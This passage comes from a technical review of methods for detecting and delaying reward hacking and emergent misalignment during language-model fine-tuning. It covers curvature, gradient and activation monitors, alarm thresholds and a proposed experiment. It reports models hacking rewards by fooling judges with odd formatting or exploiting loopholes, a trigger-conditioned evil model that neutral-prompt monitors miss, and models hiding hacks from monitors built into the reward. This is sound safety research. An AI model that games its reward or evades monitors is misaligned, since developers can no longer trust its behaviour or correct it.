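The loss can also be flat around a policy that hacks its reward. In the one-parameter toy model with hack rate h, the curvature of the reward loss at h = 99% is about 0.01, the same size as at h = 1%. Once the model has fully adopted a hack that works every time, its reward varies little, so both the gradient and the curvature become small.

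Ackermann and colleagues warn that if the proxy reward has flat but incorrect maxima, penalising the gradient could steer training towards them. Monitoring the gradient norm could then mislead the developer. They did not see this in their experiments and knew of no proxy reward with such maxima. However, it seems easy to construct one, such as a test harness that passes any program that exits early.

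### How the flattening methods work

Gradient regularization adds a penalty of (γ/2)‖g‖² to the loss, where g is the gradient of the loss and γ sets the penalty's strength. The gradient of the penalty is γHg, where H is the Hessian, so each update includes a Hessian-vector product. Ackermann and colleagues estimate Hg by taking a small step along g, recomputing the gradient and dividing the change in the gradient by the step size.

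Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. To first order, this gradient is g + ρHg/‖g‖, so SAM also adds a multiple of Hg, and neither method computes an eigenvalue.

The toy model shows how such a penalty could delay hacking even if hacked policies were no sharper than honest ones. With the loss −h, gradient regularization multiplies the speed of learning by

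1 − γh(1 − h)(1 − 2h).

When γ is 5, the model learns the hack at about half the normal speed at h = 20%, but about one and a half times the normal speed at h = 80%. The hack still takes over eventually. When γ is 20, h stops rising at about 6%. The same would happen to an honest behaviour that started equally rare, because the penalty holds back any rare behaviour that training rewards.

Ackermann and colleagues' method differs from this calculation only in reusing the same responses for both gradients without reweighting them. This saves time but omits the ss' term of the reward Hessian, without which the penalty would have no effect in the toy model.

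They also compared this shortcut with two more exact versions on the summarization task, using one run for each setting. The shortcut reached a win rate of 58.4% at its best setting, compared with 54.6% for reweighting the responses and 53.0% for generating new ones. More accurate estimates of the reward landscape's curvature did not produce better models, so flattening that landscape may not be the only reason the method works.

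### Results for gradient regularization

Gradient regularization had the clearest benefits when a weak model judged the answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with no penalty, with a KL penalty, or with gradient regularization and no KL penalty. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to reference answers for AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and accuracy on test problems for GSM8K.

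| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with rule-based reward, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with rule-based reward, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K with model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
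| GSM8K with model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the GSM8K problems before training, but only 1.9% after training with a judge and no penalty. In the equivalent run with the smaller model, responses filled with brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge. Gradient regularization prevented the collapse, although training with the judge still gave worse results than training with the rule-based reward.

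The comparison between gradient regularization and the KL penalty isn't completely even. Gradient regularization used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the other methods used 3 × 10⁻⁶. The researchers tuned the strength of both penalties on AlpacaFarm but didn't tune either on GSM8K, so the AlpacaFarm comparison is fairer.

In another experiment, they varied the strength of the gradient penalty on the summarization task. Stronger penalties gave a lower Bradley–Terry loss, and the strongest brought it below its value at the start of training. This is better evidence than the matching curves because they changed the penalty deliberately and the reward model's accuracy changed with it.

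Ackermann and colleagues also found that they could reduce the gradient indirectly by using reference resets. Each reset makes the current policy the reference point for the KL penalty, in place of the starting model. Most of their runs with resets did this every 200 steps. On the summarization task, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1% and that of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 54.1% to 70.2%. The win rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B barely changed, going from 82.5% to 82.0%.

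Resets worked better than weakening the KL penalty, whether from the start or during training. Their effect therefore does not seem to come only from a weaker penalty, even though in theory the best policy after k rounds with penalty strength β is the same as the best policy after one round with strength β/k. For Pythia 1B, resets and weaker penalties reached similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. The true reward therefore depended on how training reached a given proxy reward, which is consistent with the flatness argument but does not prove it.

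### Hacking delayed but not prevented

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient regularization and SAM on a harder case. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. They then measured the true reward on prompts without the loophole. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training problems.

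| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization and SAM kept more of the true reward through the first epoch, but with both methods the true reward had fallen to zero by the end of the second. This resembles the toy model with a moderate penalty, where the hack spreads more slowly at first but still takes over.

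The contrast with the GSM8K results could have several causes. Gradient regularization may need different tuning for this task, and Deng and colleagues used the same general training settings for every method. The type of hack may also matter. Fooling a judge with odd formatting might require a particular response, while a loophole that works on every problem could give the model a broad, flat region of high reward. Measuring the sharpness of both hacked models would test this explanation, but neither study did so.

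### Trusted directions

The method in the last three rows of the table controls the direction of updates instead of the sharpness of the landscape. Deng and colleagues first train the model briefly on clean examples. They then apply a singular value decomposition to the change in each weight matrix, which splits the change into simple parts ordered by size, and keep the output directions of the 1, 5 or 10 largest parts. During reinforcement learning, they project each gradient onto these trusted directions and discard the rest.

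This kept the true reward near 0.5 for two epochs. However, the rank-5 and rank-10 runs avoided hacking only until about step 200, while the rank-1 run avoided it for all 400 steps shown. The batch settings suggest about 95 steps per epoch, so the second epoch probably ended at about step 190. The table may therefore stop just before the rank-5 and rank-10 runs began to hack.

The method also requires clean examples, which the other methods did not use. Limiting updates to a few directions could delay hacking by restricting learning in general, although the high true reward suggests that learning was not blocked completely. A run with random directions of the same rank, like the controls in Xu's grokking experiments, would show how much the choice of directions matters.

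Deng and colleagues chose this approach because hacking runs changed direction more than clean ones. They compared the main direction of the total weight change at steps 20 and 80, using a similarity score that is 1 when the two directions match. In the clean run, the average similarity was about 0.8 for nearly all types of weight matrix. In the hacking run, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and it fell below 0.1 in some layers.

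This comparison can't provide early warning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, so the model was already hacking by step 80. The turn could have come before, during or after the onset of hacking. Comparing each checkpoint with the one ten steps earlier would help show when the turn happened.

A change of direction may not be specific to hacking either. Suppose a model first moves 1 unit along one direction, then learns a second skill by moving 2 units along a perpendicular one. The cosine similarity between its weight change after the first move and its total weight change after both is only 0.45. Fair controls would therefore include both a run that learns a new, legitimate skill halfway through and a run that keeps improving at the same task.

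### Whether sharpness rises first

The run with a mathematics judge comes closest to showing a warning. Ackermann and colleagues report that the gradient norm increased as hacking began, but they do not report an increase beforehand. For this setup, they plotted the judge's score, the true accuracy and the gradient norm, but no measure of curvature, so the results don't show when curvature changed. Their appendices report no Hessian eigenvalues or lead times.

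We would also expect the gradient to rise when a model learns any rewarded behaviour. In the toy model, the gradient has size h(1 − h), where h is the hack rate. It grows from 0.01 to 0.09 as the hack rate goes from 1% to 10%, and reaches 0.25 at a hack rate of 50%. These figures, like those for the curvature, would be the same if the rewarded behaviour were producing a correct proof.

Reference resets would cause false alarms for a similar reason. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked while the proxy reward rose quickly, and then the norm fell again. A monitor with a fixed threshold could trigger after every reset, even though runs with resets usually ended with a higher true reward than runs without them.

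Large gradients can also be a sign of ordinary instability. Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, measure sharpness by the gradient norm and reduce it by giving less weight to tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their method produced fewer gradient spikes and raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 43.0% on one set of mathematics experiments. They did not measure the Hessian or a gap between proxy and true reward. Their results suggest that smoother updates help training, and that gradient spikes occur even when the reward is based on checking the answer directly.

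Melo and colleagues use curvature to anticipate unstable updates. Before each update, their method uses the final layer's Hessian and Fisher matrix to estimate how much the update would change the objective and the policy. It then removes the tokens that contribute most to abrupt changes, usually fewer than 8% of all tokens. With a high learning rate and small batches, this kept training stable where ordinary GRPO collapsed.

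That forecast covers only the next update and predicts collapse rather than hacking. An update that teaches the model to exploit a loophole raises the proxy objective, so the estimated change in that objective would look like an improvement. The estimated change in policy could flag a sudden hack, but it would also flag any equally sudden improvement, and it might miss a hack that spread slowly.

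Controls with an uninformative reward could help separate the effects of the reward from the effects of the optimizer. *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that gradients became concentrated in a few directions when Qwen3-1.7B trained on verifiable rewards, but not when it trained on random rewards or with supervised fine-tuning. The concentration therefore seems to depend on learning from an informative reward, but a reward that the model can hack is also informative. To find out whether the concentration is specific to hacking, researchers would need to compare training on a reward with a loophole to training on the same reward with the loophole closed.

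Testing whether curvature rises before the true reward changes would add only about 1% to the time of an ordinary run. In the mathematics experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and gradient regularization added 0.09 seconds to the update. A developer could compute the same difference of gradients without using it in the update, so that the model could still learn to hack the reward. Reweighting the responses would restore the missing ss' term. Logging the curvature along the gradient, g'Hg/g'g, and the true reward at every step would show which changed first.

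## Setting an alarm and comparing it with cheaper signals

To use curvature readings as an alarm, a developer needs a rule for deciding after each reading whether to act or carry on. The developer has to set this rule using some runs and test it on others, because someone choosing a threshold after seeing the misbehaviour can nearly always find one that was crossed beforehand. The alarm also has to outperform signals that are easier to obtain, some of which already have measured error rates.

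### From readings to an alarm

The first few readings of a run can serve as its baseline, but a short fine-tuning run may have none to spare. Benign control runs with the same settings give a better one. Let m(t) and s(t) be the mean and standard deviation of the curvature measure at step t across those runs. Each reading x(t) from a new run then becomes a score:

z(t) = (x(t) − m(t)) / s(t).

The score is 0 if the reading matches the benign average at that step and 3 if it is three standard deviations higher. Comparing readings at the same step removes changes that every run shares, such as those due to the learning-rate schedule.

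A simple rule raises an alarm when z exceeds 3. If the noise is normal and independent, a benign run with 50 readings has a 6.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two high readings in a row makes false alarms very rare but delays each true alarm by one reading. Real readings are correlated, so the developer should count false alarms in actual benign runs instead of relying on this calculation.

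Slow changes call for a change-point rule, which adds up small excesses over time. A common one, known as CUSUM, keeps a running total

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5)

and sounds the alarm when S exceeds 5. If curvature settles 1.5 standard deviations above the benign average, this takes about six readings, while the threshold rule takes 15 on average. Both rules have a similar chance of a false alarm over 50 readings.

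Runs used to test the rule should come from different datasets, not just different random seeds. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor based on a model's internal activations. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe checkpoints, was 94.7% on new seeds of familiar datasets but only 71.7% when the dataset was also new.

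### How often an alarm is right

Sensitivity is the share of misbehaving runs in which the alarm sounds before onset. The false-alarm rate is the share of well-behaved runs in which it sounds at all. Neither is enough alone, since an alarm that sounds at step 1 of every run has perfect sensitivity and the longest possible lead time, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

Usable lead time is the lead time minus the delay in measuring and acting. Suppose the monitor measures a checkpoint from step 100, the result arrives at step 104, and a follow-up test finishes at step 112. If misaligned behaviour begins at step 120, the lead time is 20 steps but only 8 are usable. Pausing the run during the test would raise the usable lead time to 16 steps but leave hardware idle.

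If misbehaviour is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm is usually wrong when it sounds. Suppose 10 of 100 runs will hack their reward, and the alarm sounds in 90% of these and 20% of the rest. It gives 9 true alarms and 18 false ones, so one alarm in three is right. If only 1 run in 100 hacks its reward, about one alarm in 23 is right.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. If it triggers an expensive behavioural test, the developer tests 27 runs instead of 100 and misses one hacking run. Abandoning all 27 flagged runs would waste 18 good ones.

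Small studies leave these rates very uncertain. If an alarm catches 9 of 10 hacking runs, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 54 of 60, the interval narrows to 80% to 96%.

### Gradients and KL divergence

Most training software already logs the gradient norm, so using it takes no extra compute. Ackermann and colleagues saw it rise as hacking began, but it also spiked after harmless reference resets.

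A gradient contains more information than its length. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) computes the gradient for the reasoning in a single response and compresses it into a short vector, which is used to classify the response as a hack or not. On mathematics, code and logic tasks, the method detected hacking over 25% better, in relative terms, than other monitors, including one that reads the reasoning text. Because the method classifies responses the model has already written, it could warn that hacking is about to spread, but not that a first hack is coming.

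The KL divergence from the starting model is also easy to measure. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that with a LoRA adapter it takes only one extra forward pass, with the adapter switched off, and no second model in memory. They compute it on the training data, but a monitor would also need prompts on other subjects.

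When Kaczér and colleagues used the divergence as a penalty, it largely prevented emergent misalignment but also made it harder for the model to learn a harmless arithmetic task that was very different from its earlier behaviour. An alarm based on the divergence would probably also go off during that task.

### Outliers in a reward model

When training uses a learned reward model, its internal representation can show that responses have become unusual. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into a vector that keeps what predicts human preference and discards the rest. Their outlier test has four steps:

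1. Compute the vectors for responses from the supervised model and from the model in training.
2. Find the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the supervised model's vectors, then give each new vector s the squared Mahalanobis distance (s − μ)'Σ⁻¹(s − μ).
3. Convert this distance to a p-value, using the chi-squared distribution.
4. Report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01.

The distance accounts for how much responses normally vary in each direction. Suppose the vectors have two independent components with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 1 unit from the mean along the first component is ordinary, with a p-value of 0.61, but a response 1 unit away along the second is ten standard deviations from the mean. If training has not changed the responses, about 1% should count as outliers.

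Across four language models, the share of outliers stayed low early in reinforcement learning, then rose sharply in runs with a standard reward model. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacks also tended to be outliers. Miao and colleagues propose using the measure to stop training early, but their main results do not show how far in advance it would warn of hacking. The GPT-4 labels covered familiar faults, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the results are weaker evidence about new kinds of hack.

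The method needs InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to hacks. It can't be applied directly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which may not use a reward model.

### Activation directions for traits

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Developers find it by comparing the model's average activations when it expresses the trait and when it doesn't. Nghiem and colleagues built persona vectors for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, openness to correction, sycophancy and confidence. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A regression fitted on earlier runs used these seven measurements to predict the share of misaligned answers, and the alarm went off when the prediction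 exceeded 6%.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared it with other signals at 468 checkpoints. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of answers were misaligned.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
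| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the adapter's weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

This is the error rate a curvature monitor has to compete with, but it is not evidence of early warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before onset in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor for deciding when to run a behavioural test.

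The alarm never sounded in the 12 test runs that stayed safe, but all 12 used the same dataset, and zero out of 12 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 22%. A matched experiment, which trained models on either reckless or safety-conscious answers to the same questions about extreme sports, gives stronger evidence of specificity. In LLaMA, the safety-conscious runs moved 72% as far along the trait directions as the reckless runs, but their predicted misalignment was 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints.

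The alarm transfers less well to new settings. Without recalibration, the version with the lowest error rates missed 22% of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning and all of them in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It never sounded in runs that started from an already misaligned model. In longer benign runs of 626 steps, an alarm based only on the distance moved along the main direction of change flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adding the step number to the calculation reduced this to at most 2.8% in each model. Curvature also drifts during benign training, so a curvature alarm needs the same correction.

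Activations can be more sensitive than a behavioural test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into interpretable features, to study GPT-4o. One feature, which responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad. The misalignment score was still 0% at that point, and rose above zero only at higher shares of bad data (25% for health advice and 75% for code).

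Those figures compare separate models after training, so the feature appears earlier as the share of bad data increases, not earlier in a training run. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) finds that signs of hacking often appear in activations before the final output, but that lead is within a single response. Both findings make it plausible that activations could give warning during training, but neither measures whether they do.

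What an activation monitor detects also depends on the prompts used. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to become evil only after a trigger phrase showed the "evil" activation pattern only when the phrase was present. An activation monitor run on neutral prompts would miss that model's behaviour, and so would a curvature measurement on the same prompts.

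### Small behavioural tests at every checkpoint

The most direct alternative to measuring curvature is a short test of the behaviour itself. Nghiem and colleagues used 72 questions with one answer each, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if at least five answers were misaligned. This test misses a checkpoint whose true rate of misaligned answers is 10% about 14% of the time, and wrongly flags one whose true rate is 3% about 7% of the time. With 720 answers, both error rates become negligible.

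If a developer plans only a few runs, testing each one directly may also take less work than calibrating another monitor. The short test requires 936 answers for a run with 13 checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues needed labels from 12 runs, or about 11,000 answers, to calibrate the trait monitor for one model.

A behavioural test can even give early warning if one problem tends to appear before another. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, truthfulness failures appeared before broader misalignment.

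### Predicting reward hacking before training

SimHack, the simulator by Deng and colleagues, starts with the probabilities that each training prompt will get a correct, hacked or other response. At each simulated step, it samples responses to the prompts scheduled for that step from these probabilities and scores each response against the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does. It then updates the probabilities for every prompt, because learning to hack one problem can make hacking more likely on another.

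For example, if the chance of a hack is 1%, a group of 16 responses contains at least one hack 15% of the time, while a group of 64 does 47% of the time. This helps explain why hacking tended to take over sooner when the model wrote more responses per prompt. The starting hack rate alone was a poor predictor of how soon this happened, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach hacks in half of their responses.

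SimHack's 11.3% error in predicting onset is an average over eight training recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. It also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual onset. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. SimHack did better partly because it averages over 100 simulations, while a median of five runs is noisy.

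One recipe had an error of exactly zero under both methods, which would happen if none of its runs reached onset and all had the final step as their onset date. Excluding that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

SimHack learned from ten runs of a smaller model, which used about 133 GPU-hours in total. One run of the larger model used 49, so SimHack could save compute overall after three avoided runs. This calculation leaves out the roughly one million responses needed to estimate the larger model's starting chances. That is about 20 times as many responses as a typical run generates, although one estimate can be reused for every recipe that begins with the same model.

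Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose four orders for the training prompts, which delayed the onset of hacking in real runs by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. But the simulator needs a known loophole, a reliable hack detector and reference runs on prompts from the same pool. It predicts what usually happens under a training recipe, so a monitor could still help by showing that a particular run is heading towards hacking sooner than usual.

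### What curvature has to add

The table compares the signals by the access they need, the work at each check and their measured timing.

| Signal | Access needed | Work at each check | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Training logs | None | Rises with hacking |
| KL divergence | Token probabilities | One or two forward passes | No lead time measured |
| Reward-model outliers | Responses and InfoRM | One reward-model pass per response | No lead time measured |
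| Trait directions | Activations | 115 prompts, no generation | Median lead of zero |
| Behavioural test | Outputs only | 72 to 720 judged answers | Defines the onset |
| SimHack | Earlier labelled runs | Almost none after set-up | Forecast before training |
| Curvature along the update | Weights and gradients | Two gradient passes | No lead time measured in fine-tuning |

Curvature is worth including in the alarm only if it improves predictions that already use the other signals. To test this, a researcher can use two models to predict, at every checkpoint before onset, whether onset will come within the next 20 steps. One model uses the step number, training loss, gradient norm, KL divergence, trait scores and a small behavioural test, and the other uses all of these plus curvature. If both models raise false alarms in 10% of benign runs, curvature helps if adding it increases the share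 of harmful runs detected from, say, 70% to 85%. If the share stays at 70%, curvature hasn't improved the alarm, however strongly it correlates with misalignment.

This comparison must use whole runs that neither model was fitted on. Neighbouring checkpoints in a run are so similar that splitting them between fitting and testing would make both models look better than they are.

### A decisive experiment

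The alarm needs testing in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with enough runs to estimate its sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately. The following design would take 275 runs.

| Purpose | Models and conditions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Set the supervised rule | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: two topics, harmful and benign, five seeds. Qwen2.5-14B: two topics, benign only, five seeds | 50 |
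| Test the supervised rule | All three models: two new topics, harmful and benign, ten seeds | 120 |
| Vary the optimizer | Llama-3.1-8B: one topic, harmful and benign, ten seeds, first with momentum gradient descent and then with Adam at half the learning rate | 40 |
| Set the reinforcement-learning rule | Qwen3-0.6B: loophole open and closed, ten seeds. Qwen3-4B: loophole closed, five seeds | 25 |
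| Test the reinforcement-learning rule | Both Qwen3 models: loophole open and closed, ten new seeds | 40 |

The harmful and benign answers should respond to the same prompts and have similar lengths. Medical advice and extreme sports could be used to set the rule, and financial and legal advice to test it. The main runs should use Adam with a constant learning rate after warmup. For reinforcement learning, the coding environment that Deng and colleagues used is a good choice because a program can check both the true reward and the hack. At Deng and colleagues' average rates, the 65 reinforcement-learning runs would take about 1,800 GPU-hours before any curvature measurements. The dataset they plan to release contains responses, rewards and labels, which are not enough to compute a Hessian.

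Supervised runs of about 120 steps need a checkpoint every two steps, because ten-step spacing would hide a curvature change that comes only a few steps before misalignment. The researchers can measure curvature at every checkpoint but start by sampling 720 answers to test behaviour at every tenth step. If the misalignment rate crosses the threshold between two of these tests, they then test the checkpoints in between. In reinforcement learning, they can use the responses generated for training to check for the onset of misalignment at every step.

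The researchers should name one main measure in advance, because if they test five independent measures that each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. The best candidate is curvature along the update direction, measured on a held-out behaviour loss with fixed Adam scales. The largest and most negative eigenvalues can be secondary measures. The researchers should also record the signals that take less compute, including the slope of the held-out loss along the update, at the same checkpoints.

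A reasonable standard, registered before the test runs begin, would require the alarm to go off at least ten usable steps before onset in 70% of harmful runs, and in no more than 10% of benign runs. It should also catch more harmful runs than a combination of signals that need less compute, at the same false-alarm rate. Sixty harmful supervised runs are only just enough to show this. If adding curvature catches six runs that the other signals miss and loses none that they catch, the two-sided p-value is 0.03, but if it gains eight and loses two, the p-value is 0.11.

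The result would count against curvature if the alarm usually came at or after the onset of misalignment, sounded as often in benign runs as in harmful ones, or did no better than an alarm at a fixed step. It would also count against curvature if signals that take less compute did equally well, since the developer could use those instead. If too few harmful runs become misaligned, the experiment is inconclusive.

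The runs with other optimizer settings would need their own alarm thresholds, so they serve as a simpler test of whether curvature, at equal training loss, still separates harmful from benign runs before misaligned behaviour begins. If it does so only with Adam at the original learning rate, any alarm should be limited to that setting.

### When the alarm sounds

The developer should first save the weights, the optimizer's state and the readings that triggered the alarm, then pause the run if possible. The larger behavioural test, which comes next, should cover subjects outside the fine-tuning data and, in reinforcement learning, compare the proxy reward with the true one.

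If the test finds misbehaviour, the safest choice is to stop training and return to the last checkpoint that passed. Training can continue from there at a lower learning rate, but this may only delay the problem, so the tests should be more frequent. For reward hacking, closing the loophole matters more than changing the learning rate.

Corrective training can also work. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 steps. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps, so the developer should repeat the whole test, not just the part that failed.

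Any signal that enters the training objective, for instance through a penalty on the curvature measure used for the alarm, needs recalibrating before it can serve as an alarm again. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research in which models learned to hide their hacking from a monitor that was part of the reward. At least one behavioural test should stay out of training.

If the larger test finds nothing, the run can continue with more frequent tests until the longest lead time seen in calibration has passed. If the behaviour has still not appeared by then, the developer should record a false alarm and include it when next setting the threshold.
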